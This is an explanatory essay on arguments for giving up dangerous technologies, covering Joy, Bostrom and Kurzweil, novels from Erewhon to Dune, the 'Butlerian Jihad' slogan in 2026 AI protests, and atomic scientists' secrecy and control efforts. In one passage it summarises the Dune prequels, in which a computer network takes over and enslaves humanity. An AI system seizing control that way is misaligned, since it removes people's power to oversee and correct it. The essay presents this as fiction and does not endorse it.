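# Arguments for giving up dangerous technologies, from Bill Joy to the vulnerable world hypothesis

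## What it means to give up a technology

Technological relinquishment is the choice not to develop a technology, or not to pursue the knowledge behind it, because of its dangers. Advocates have applied the idea to technologies including nuclear and biological weapons, self-copying machines and artificial intelligence.

Three writers have done most to shape the modern debate. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), called for limits on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Martin Rees, a cosmologist and then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century in *Our Final Century* (2003). The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asked what the world would have to change if some future invention would devastate civilization by default.

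### Relinquishment and its neighbours

Joy described relinquishment as a limit on developing technologies "that are too dangerous", and he meant it to cover the search for "certain kinds of knowledge" as well. In *Promise and Peril*, a rebuttal published the same year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) interpreted the term more broadly, as "the wholesale abandonment of certain fields of research". Much of their disagreement stems from this difference between a limit and wholesale abandonment.

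Several other policies resemble relinquishment. One is regulating use, which lets a technology exist but restricts who may have it and for what purpose. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis (the writing of genetic sequences to order) as a service, so that customers wouldn't need their own machines. This would restrict access to DNA synthesis without giving up the technology.

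Delaying a technology differs from giving it up, because delay only changes when the technology arrives. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas reserves the term "restraint" for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from deployment. Delay can still be useful because, as Bostrom points out, the order of inventions matters even if every possible one will eventually be made. Ideally, protective inventions should come before the destructive ones they guard against.

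With secrecy, researchers do the work and then try to keep the results from spreading. Bostrom thinks censorship is at best a stopgap, since someone else can make the same discovery independently. A ban on a finished weapon comes even later. States destroy their stocks or promise not to use them, but the people who built the weapon still know how to make it.

Writers do not apply these distinctions strictly. Joy counted the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and the 1993 treaty against chemical weapons as relinquishments, although armies had already used poison gas in the First World War.

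Whether a technology counts as given up also depends on why it was stopped. Maas lists dozens of technologies that governments and companies delayed, dropped or never built, many for reasons that had little to do with danger. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early version of an internet, and conflicts of interest within the French state elite ended work on hovertrains. Other cases fit the definition better, such as several exotic systems for delivering nuclear weapons that the United States passed over because of treaty commitments and worries about risk. Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint has happened because technologies that were never built get little attention. He concedes that the reasons behind a cancelled project are hard to untangle, so his list is better evidence that promising technologies can go unbuilt than that fear of them was the cause.

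### How much, at what stage, and who enforces it

Proposals for relinquishment differ in how much they would give up. At one extreme, Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people, wanted to get rid of all modern technology. Bostrom considers the same extreme in the abstract and rejects it. He counts scientific ideas and institutional designs as technology, so a complete stop would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere.

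A less sweeping proposal would give up a whole field, such as nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. Kurzweil thinks this is untenable too, because nanotechnology is the result of a long trend towards smaller components, and many groups pursue it for unrelated ends, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. He prefers "fine-grained" relinquishment, which gives up particular dangerous designs while the field carries on. His example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler founded. Under it, nanotechnologists would not develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Bostrom gives a similar example from nuclear engineering. He would discourage research into laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, because he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for an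 easier route to a bomb.

Proposals also differ on whether work should stop at research, development or deployment. Joy would stop some inquiries at the research stage. The Foresight guideline allows research but forbids building the device. A halt at deployment allows a working version to exist but keeps it out of use. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb of 10 gigatons, some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, never got past the planning stage, according to Maas, whereas treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era when they were already running.

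An early halt offers more protection if the knowledge itself is the danger, but the decision must be made with the least information. In *Our Fragile Future*, a Vision interview, Rees said that scientists cannot predict how others will apply their research.

The only person enforcing a decision to give up a technology may be the individual scientist. Joy, who spent his career trying to make software more reliable, wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he came to believe that this work made the world more dangerous. A profession can also adopt a code of conduct, a state can pass laws and withdraw funds, and a world authority, if one existed, could compel states. Joy combined several of these approaches, calling for an oath for scientists and engineers like the Hippocratic oath, whistleblowers willing to accept serious personal consequences, and a system of verification "on an unprecedented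 scale" that would reach into private companies and computer networks. Bostrom describes a global institution that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then inspect as intrusively as necessary. One scientist's refusal leaves everyone else free to do the work. A world authority would not have that weakness, but people would have to create it and then live under it.

Biological weapons can be placed on all three scales. Governments gave up one class of weapon and let the rest of biology continue. They banned development and production but did not forbid the study of dangerous germs. States were the enforcers. The United States renounced the weapons unilaterally, and the 1972 convention then extended the commitment to other countries. Joy called the American decision a "shining example" of relinquishment. By his account, it was based on self-interest, because the weapons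 would take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them.

### Dual use

Most of the technologies in this debate are harder to divide up than that because they are "dual use", a term for research or tools that serve both beneficial and destructive ends. Kurzweil said that biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. Rees told Vision that "we can't avoid the risks without denying ourselves the benefits".

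Dual use also makes cheating harder to detect. Nuclear technology, Joy wrote, divided reasonably well into civilian and military parts, and inspectors could measure radioactivity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics do not divide that way, and companies rather than government laboratories do most of the work. He argued that verification gets harder in direct proportion to the difficulty of telling forbidden activities from legitimate ones. This is as much a problem for Kurzweil's narrow version as for Joy's broad one. Banning a single design deprives society of far less than banning a whole field, but inspectors then have to find that design among many permitted ones that look like it.

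### The argument in four steps

Writers put the case for relinquishment in different words, but it usually has this form:

1. A coming technology will let a few people, or even one, do vast harm.
2. Defences against it will not keep pace.
3. Nobody can recall the knowledge once it is out.
4. People must therefore forgo the technology, or bring it under control before it arrives.

A critic can deny any one of these and accept the rest.

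The claim about small groups rests on a contrast with older weapons. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, and Bostrom notes that only states are believed ever to have had such bombs. In Joy's view, the newer technologies would need no rare materials or large facilities. Unlike a bomb, they could also copy themselves, so one machine could become many. Rees added in his interview with Vision that a small fraction of people have always had the urge to do mass harm but were limited by their means. Someone could reject this first claim by arguing that the technology will not work or will stay too difficult for amateurs.

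Joy argued that defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy replied that such a system could develop autoimmune problems and attack the biosphere. Kurzweil countered that defences against computer viruses had kept the damage to well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that software viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that lethal replicators would provoke a far more intense response. That may be true, but an intense response is not necessarily a fast one, and the harm might be irreversible, whereas a computer can be restored from a backup.

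The third claim sets relinquishment apart from ordinary regulation, which can wait until harm appears. As Bostrom puts it, "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." But people who know how to make a technology cannot always make it. If it depends on a scarce ingredient, as nuclear weapons do, governments can guard the ingredient after the knowledge has spread. The claim therefore applies fully only to technologies whose materials are widely available.

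The last step contains two different remedies. Joy's is to give up the technology. Bostrom thinks it sensible to give up particularly dangerous lines of work but does not expect that to be enough, so he turns to controls set up in advance: policing good enough to stop any individual from using a destructive invention, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. These controls would let invention continue, but they would restrict everybody, whereas giving up a technology restricts inventors. A critic may accept the danger and reject both remedies. In a reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the philosopher Max More called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and said that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

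The argument also needs two premises that the four steps leave out. The first is that the harm avoided outweighs the benefits lost or the freedoms given up, and Bostrom explicitly declines to say whether it does. The second is that people can recognise a dangerous technology before they have it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He admits that slowing dangerous work makes no sense unless there are some clues to a ball's colour before it is drawn.

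### Extinction, existential catastrophe and collapse

"Vast harm" covers events of very different sizes, and writers who give probabilities for it often mean different events. The simplest case is extinction, in which no humans are left. Existential catastrophe is a wider category. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to drastically and permanently ruin its chances of a desirable future. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) gives examples in which people survive. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic reduces humanity to subsistence and advanced civilization never re-emerges. In another, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world.

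A civilization's collapse counts as existential only if it is permanent. Bostrom writes that even after a global nuclear war, one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually, so anyone who calls a collapse existential has to explain why they would not. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly hold in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a catastrophe may not be existential if humans survive, can restore a viable civilization and keep meaningful influence over their future.

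Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit on why the line matters morally. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent any future generations from existing.

Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, meaning that humanity survives but never attains anything near the technology it could have had. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* explicitly states that a complete and lasting halt to invention would be such a catastrophe. Readers who do not regard a technologically modest future as a disaster will disagree. Under these definitions, world government is not a safe alternative either, given Greaves's example of the permanent regime.

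For the 2019 paper Bostrom set a lower threshold, which he called civilizational devastation and defined as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. A 15 per cent death toll would be more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Humanity could recover completely from such a disaster, but Bostrom chose the lower threshold because preventing one might already justify drastic measures.

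Rees gave even odds on a different question, whether "our present civilisation on earth" will last the century. Tickell's sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, quotes the sentence from Rees's book. Rees told Vision that he meant a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would die.

A 2022 forecasting tournament illustrates how much estimates of risk depend on the event chosen. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent. For "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, the figures were 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

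## Societies that gave up machines in fiction, from Erewhon to Dune

Novelists worked out a case for giving up machines long before the weapons and laboratories that worried Joy existed. Several also imagined how a society would enforce the decision and what it would lose. The most detailed early case is by Samuel Butler, an English writer who lived in New Zealand for four years in the early 1860s.

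### Butler's case against the machines

Butler got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. In June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. In it, Butler applied Darwin's theory to engineering and treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. He argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, but much faster. Engineers were also giving machines more ways to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

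Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, since they would need people to breed and repair them. He thought people might even be better off tame than wild. He still wanted "war to the death", with every machine destroyed and humanity back in its primeval condition. If readers thought this impossible, he added, that only proved that their servitude had begun. This reasoning turns any practical objection into evidence for his case, which is one sign that he was not entirely serious.

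Nine years later Butler, in *Erewhon* (1872), expanded the letter into three chapters of a novel. A traveller reaches a remote country whose people keep machines only as museum pieces. A scholar gives him the treatise that led their ancestors to destroy the rest some five hundred years earlier. Its unnamed author reasons roughly like this:

1. Consciousness once arose on a planet that had none, so nobody can rule out its arising in machines.
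2. Machines change far faster than living things. The existing ones are harmless, but they are quickly becoming something else.
3. People already serve machines. Stokers feed the engines, miners dig the fuel, and anyone who neglects to use the best machines loses out to competitors who do use them.
4. This dependence is growing, so a revolt will cost more the longer people delay it.
5. The country must therefore stop mechanical progress at once and destroy its more advanced machines.

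The treatise's least fanciful argument is about competition, because it holds even if machines never develop desires. Owners improve their machines for fear that rivals will overtake them, so no owner can safely stop alone. The author therefore appeals to the whole country and expects nothing from individual inventors.

He also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. He replies that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee either, and that people may do for machines what the bee does for clover. When the objection is that an engine has no will of its own, he replies that the engine driver has none either, since the driver's masters control him through food and warmth much as he controls the engine through coal and water.

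Other critics say that the change will take thousands of years and leave people comfortable throughout. The author has no further arguments and says only that he shrinks with horror from the thought that anything could surpass his race, and that he trusts his compatriots feel the same. His case therefore rests on pride in being human, and it gives readers who would accept a comfortable domestication no reason to destroy the machines.

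The treatise is more moderate than the letter about how much to destroy. Its author estimates that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every machine and all knowledge of mechanics. Losing steam power alone would be like doubling the population without adding any food. He therefore proposes to destroy only the improvements of the last three hundred years, though he would have liked to add another two hundred. The Erewhonians argue for several years over whether to ban a type of mangle, a laundry press popular with washerwomen. They finally rule it dangerous and settle on a limit of 271 years, which is just long enough to include it.

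The joke illustrates a real problem in drafting a ban. A rule against "dangerous machines" would aim at the right thing, but officials would have to argue over whether each machine, even a mangle, was dangerous. A machine's age is easy to establish, but it is a poor guide to danger.

### The reply, and whether Butler meant any of it

Only one Erewhonian seriously tries to answer the treatise. He argues that machines are extra limbs, and that man is a "machinate mammal" who leaves many of his limbs lying about the world until he needs them. A spade lengthens the forearm, and a pocket-book holds part of the memory. A train is "a seven-leagued foot that five hundred may own at once". If he is right, machines are not a rival race, and destroying them would be a kind of amputation.

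This writer also fears that machines will shield the weak from competition until the human body becomes vestigial. Butler plainly enjoyed having him conclude that the rich are more highly organised beings than the poor because they command more limbs.

The two Erewhonians disagree about whether people control their machines. A spade does nothing until somebody picks it up, which supports the defender of machines, who compares them to limbs. But the comparison does not fit well when a factory owner would go bankrupt without the latest engine and so cannot simply give it up. The other Erewhonians side with the opponent of machines.

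Some of the book's first reviewers thought the chapters were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in a preface to the second edition, dated June 1872, and professed "the most profound admiration" for the theory. He said the chapters would more naturally apply to another book, which he didn't name, that had misused analogy. In a letter to Darwin that year, he identified it as *The Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity by Bishop Joseph Butler.

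On that account, the treatise shows how a series of clever analogies can lead people to a ruinous conclusion, and Butler did not share the fear of its fictional author. The novel's narrator supports this reading when he calls the Erewhonians quick "to offer up common sense at the shrine of logic". But Butler was interested enough in the subject to rewrite the letter in 1865 and again for the novel. In 1901 he recalled that a second newspaper article, the basis of the passage on limbs, had led him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*. Butler thus went on to develop the idea he had given to the defender of machines. Later writers have nonetheless taken the attacker seriously, among them George Dyson, who named a 1997 book that Joy draws on after Butler's letter.

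### Collapse in Forster and Miller

E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) imagines the dependence that the Erewhonian treatise warned about. People live underground in single rooms, where one worldwide Machine provides their air, food and conversation. They come to worship it, and nobody understands the whole of it any more. When it starts to fail, the apparatus for repairing it fails too, and everyone underground dies. The only survivors are outcasts on the surface. No one in the story decides to give the Machine up, so Forster's subject is what happens to a society that never makes that decision. A dying character is sure that the survivors will not build another, but Forster gives no reason to believe this beyond the memory of the disaster.

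Walter Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz* (1959) gives reason to doubt that such a memory would last. After a nuclear war, the survivors kill the scientists and rulers they blame for it. They then turn on anyone educated and burn books in a campaign they call the Simplification. Isaac Leibowitz, an engineer who has become a monk, founds an order to smuggle and memorise books, and a mob kills him. His monks copy the surviving texts for centuries without understanding them. Scientists eventually recover the lost physics, partly from the monks' papers and partly by working it out themselves. By the end of the novel, states have nuclear weapons again and fight a second war with them.

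In Walter M. Miller Jr.'s *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, the Simplifiers try to destroy knowledge itself, which causes a long dark age but only delays the return of nuclear weapons. The monks speed the recovery by preserving some of that knowledge, but Miller suggests that independent discovery would eventually have brought the weapons back anyway.

### The Butlerian Jihad

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place thousands of years after the Butlerian Jihad, a successful revolt and holy war against "thinking machines". Plough's *Maniacal Visions* explains the name as a reference to Samuel Butler, who wrote *Erewhon*. The war led to a commandment in the empire's scripture: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

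*Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* (Settecase, 2024) quotes a scene from Herbert's *Dune* in which a Reverend Mother of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful religious sisterhood, objects to the ban's wording. She would have preferred a ban on machines that "counterfeit" a human mind, which might cover only machines that pass for people. Herbert's empire applies the broader original rule and does without ordinary computers.

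In *Dune*, trained people do the work of computers. Advisers called mentats learn to calculate and reason. The navigators of the Spacing Guild, which has a monopoly on travel between the stars, find safe routes using a drug that comes from a single planet. The Reverend Mother thinks the revolt against thinking machines took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop.

Herbert never narrated the war and left only hints about its cause. The Reverend Mother says that people handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but "that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them". In *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, McBryde (2026) treats this remark as the key to understanding the war, which he describes as a war on technocracy and not on technology.

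The novels support only part of that reading. Human masters may have provoked the revolt, but the commandment that came out of it forbids machines and does not mention masters. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor says that the rebels were fighting a machine-like attitude as much as the machines. McBryde argues more persuasively that Herbert had little admiration for the results. He points out that the Reverend Mother belongs to an order that profits from the feudal society the war left behind, and that a character in Herbert's last *Dune* novel attributes the Jihad's force to "mob motivation".

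The prequels that Herbert's son Brian wrote with Kevin J. Anderson, beginning with *The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), tell a more familiar story. A group of human tyrants use machines to seize power. One of them then delegates too much to a computer network, which takes over and enslaves humanity. The revolt begins after a robot kills Serena Butler's young son, and humans then destroy the machines on Earth with nuclear weapons, leaving the planet dead.

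The two versions suggest different policies. If the problem is that a few people own the machines, breaking up or supervising that ownership could be enough, and society might keep the machines. But if the machines themselves will seize control, changing who owns them won't make them safe.

### How the bans hold, and what they cost

Butler's Erewhonians established their ban through a civil war between "machinists" and "anti-machinists" that lasted many years and reportedly killed half the population. The anti-machinists used every known improvement in weaponry and invented several more during the fighting. After winning, they wiped out their opponents, wrecked the complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and books. They would presumably have lost if they had refused to use advanced weapons, and any movement or state that disarms before its rivals faces the same difficulty.

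After the war, custom was enough to maintain the ban on machines. Some three centuries later, once passions had cooled, antiquarians collected the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine had done, but nobody sane thought of using that knowledge. Erewhon is the only one of these books in which people recover a forbidden technology and leave it alone. However, high mountains hide the country from the outside world, so no industrial rival threatens it, an advantage that a real country would lack.

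Butler was less hopeful about another Erewhonian prohibition. When an earlier prophet outlawed killing animals for food, people claimed that their livestock had committed suicide, and inspectors certified that animals had been killed in self-defence. People are more likely to evade a ban on something they want every day.

Miller's Simplifiers enforce their ban through mobs, which are terrifying but cannot search everywhere. In Herbert's empire, the ban is part of religious law and has the support of schools and guilds whose power depends on the absence of computers. Even so, the planets Ix and Richese escape the worst of the Jihad and remain known for advanced machinery. The harm to the empire's people also lasts much longer than a war. They live under hereditary rulers, and whoever controls the one planet that produces the navigators' drug can threaten all interstellar travel.

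A novelist can make a ban succeed or fail, so these stories are not evidence about real societies. They do help to distinguish the harm of imposing a ban from the harm of living under it. Even peaceful Erewhon would count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition if all humanity lived that way permanently.

### "Butlerian Jihad" as a slogan

People on several sides of the dispute over AI now use Herbert's phrase. Settecase said that people did need a Butlerian Jihad, or soon would, but his subtitle proposed only that it might be time to shun generative AI. James Poulos, an editor at the conservative company Blaze Media, rejects the phrase on Christian grounds in The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*. He argues that holy wars have led to the slaughter of millions, and notes that the fictional one left Earth a burnt husk. He wants people to freely press the "off" button instead.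 In practice both men favour voluntary abstention, and they differ mostly over whether to call it a jihad.

In April 2026 police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had used the name "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) reported. Journalists at Longview Investigations had spoken to him in January, after finding him under a similar name on the Discord server of the protest group Stop AI.

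Critics of the movement against AI have cited the username, including Garry's List, whose *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* describes such attacks as "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". The article also claims that Moreno-Gama held six community roles in PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. PauseAI denied that he had any role. It said he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages, none of them explicitly calling for violence, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). A "role" on Discord can be just a label on a user's account, which may explain the contradiction. The username shows that he liked the idea of a Butlerian Jihad, but not that the novel or the campaigners moved him to violence.

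The following month, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, and social media users joked that he had declared the Jihad. Garland took up the joke in *The Pope has declared holy war on AI*, a column for the magazine *Huck*, under the heading "The New Butlerian Jihad". A guest on a Lawfare podcast described traditionalist Catholics who had asked for a Butlerian jihad and were upset not to get one. These Catholics had read the encyclical more accurately. According to Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, the pope wanted AI "disarmed" and placed under ethical oversight, so he was calling for control rather than abolition.

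Opponents of AI have also used the phrase when arguing with each other about tactics. After both the attack and the encyclical, McBryde complained that people were misreading Herbert's war as permission for vigilante violence. That September, in *whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, Weinberg (2026) welcomed the growing protests against AI but accused some of AI's other opponents of "counter-productive adventurism".

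## Atomic scientists and the control of nuclear weapons, 1939–1957

By the time Miller and Herbert published their novels, physicists had been trying to control nuclear weapons for about twenty years. They began with secrecy, which needed only the consent of other physicists. After the war, several of them helped design an international authority to take over dangerous nuclear work.

### Szilard and the secret of fission

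Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, worried about nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. In 1933 he realised that atoms that gave off two neutrons (uncharged particles) for each one that struck them could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), he also proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and thought his reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

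At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Szilard, by then in New York, saw that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

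In March 1939 the Columbia physicists found that each fission released about two neutrons. Szilard again argued for withholding the results, with support from Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee. Fermi still regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go along with the majority, and the group asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. Szilard's friends then cabled and wrote to colleagues abroad. They suggested that authors send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that editors delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts.

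Two prominent British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promised their support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, or that physicists could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the attempt.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Joliot had little sympathy with secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away and industrial power much closer, and they feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the pact. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made the pact more plausible to them. A mistaken American news release had also convinced them that the main result was already public. In early April Joliot cabled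 that his opinion was "to publish now".

The Columbia group then released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Szilard had persuaded almost everyone he needed to keep quiet, but a single group with the same result could make the others' silence pointless by publishing.

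According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an official American history, the self-censorship effort "largely collapsed" with Joliot's refusal, but physicists revived it in 1940, when the war had changed many minds. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but the group's administrator, George Pegram, sided with Szilard. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave it up in favour of deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting the element that became plutonium.

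That June, Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, began asking journal editors to send him all papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research, without government involvement. Weart concludes that scientists can censor themselves "under sufficiently deadly circumstances". The American scientists were also helping one side in a war to keep its lead. Szilard and Albert Einstein had already urged the American government to support the research, so the secrecy of 1940 protected a future bomb project rather than preventing one.

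### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, and so on around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took this "terrible possibility" to his superior, Arthur Compton. The physicist Hans Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

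Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in LA-602, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if the hot region gained energy faster than it lost it. Fusion would supply energy, but much of it would pass to electrons, which would radiate it away. Air is so transparent that this radiation would escape without keeping the region hot. Even when they deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses, they found losses exceeded gains at any temperature.

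The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures. But a bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of material completely to heat a large enough ball of air to such temperatures. The bomb in the first test contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the three physicists gave no probability of disaster and no result from which anyone could derive one. They did mention a remote chance that the reaction would spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

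Joy nevertheless wrote that a revised calculation had reduced the danger to "a three-in-a-million chance". The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her as writing that Compton would have stopped the project if the chances were more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Joy therefore presented Compton's limit as the calculated result.

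Bethe rejected the number. He wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". In 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". These explanations are hard to reconcile, since the first blames Buck and the second blames Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk humanity's survival.

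If so, the figure is some evidence of how much risk a senior scientist would accept, but not of the physics. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Kent calculates that a limit consistent with the rules on radiation hazards would be about one in a thousand trillion per year. He wants society to agree on such limits before anyone proposes an experiment. He also wants experts with no stake in the experiment to help assess the risk, unlike at Los Alamos, where the people assessing the danger were also building the bomb.

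Bethe was right that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but weapons designers did not always calculate fusion correctly. Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, released 15 megatons instead of the expected six.

### Carrying on after Germany's defeat

For many of its scientists, the main reason for the American project had been fear of a German bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason, and the project continued.

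Joy describes a meeting shortly after Germany's surrender in May 1945 at which some physicists wondered whether to stop work on the bomb. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because he thought the soon-to-be-established United Nations should know about atomic weapons from the start. Joy suspects the real reason was momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. The scientists had joined to build the bomb before Germany did, and had never agreed on what would make them stop.

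On 1 June the Interim Committee, a government advisory body, concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilard, responded within days. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) made an argument about how the government should first reveal its bombs, but did not ask it to stop making them.

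The scientists expected secrecy to fail, because researchers in other countries already knew the basic facts and the Soviet Union could probably find its own uranium. They also thought a larger stockpile would not make the United States safe, since a weaker rival might be tempted to strike first. They believed science could offer no adequate defence, so protection had to come from political agreement. The only alternative they could see was to disperse America's cities and essential industries.

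On the use of the bomb, they considered two possibilities:

- If international control was achievable, a surprise attack on Japan could ruin it, because other countries would not trust a nation that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. The United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, with representatives of the United Nations watching.
- If control was unlikely, early use was still a mistake. It would prove to rivals that the bomb worked and start the arms race sooner, when the United States could gain by extending its lead.

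The second argument would appeal even to an official who cared only about American power. Franck and colleagues acknowledged that it had a weak point, because Congress might not fund further work without a demonstration and leaks might start the race anyway. They predicted that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

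Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence reached a different conclusion in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945). They recommended telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, but they also recognised an obligation to save American lives and could propose no demonstration that seemed likely to end the war. Franck's group had asked the government to hold back, but had no means of stopping it from dropping the first bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August.

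### An authority that would own the dangerous work

Within two weeks of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for an international authority that would have the sole power to make atomic bombs and would guard the world's uranium by force. In a speech to the House of Lords that November, he predicted the hydrogen bomb and asked whether a scientific society could survive. He thought people would have to end war itself.

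In January 1946 the American government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to work out a policy. The committee appointed five consultants, with David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, as chairman. The others were Oppenheimer and the industrial executives Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne. Historians usually call the result *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

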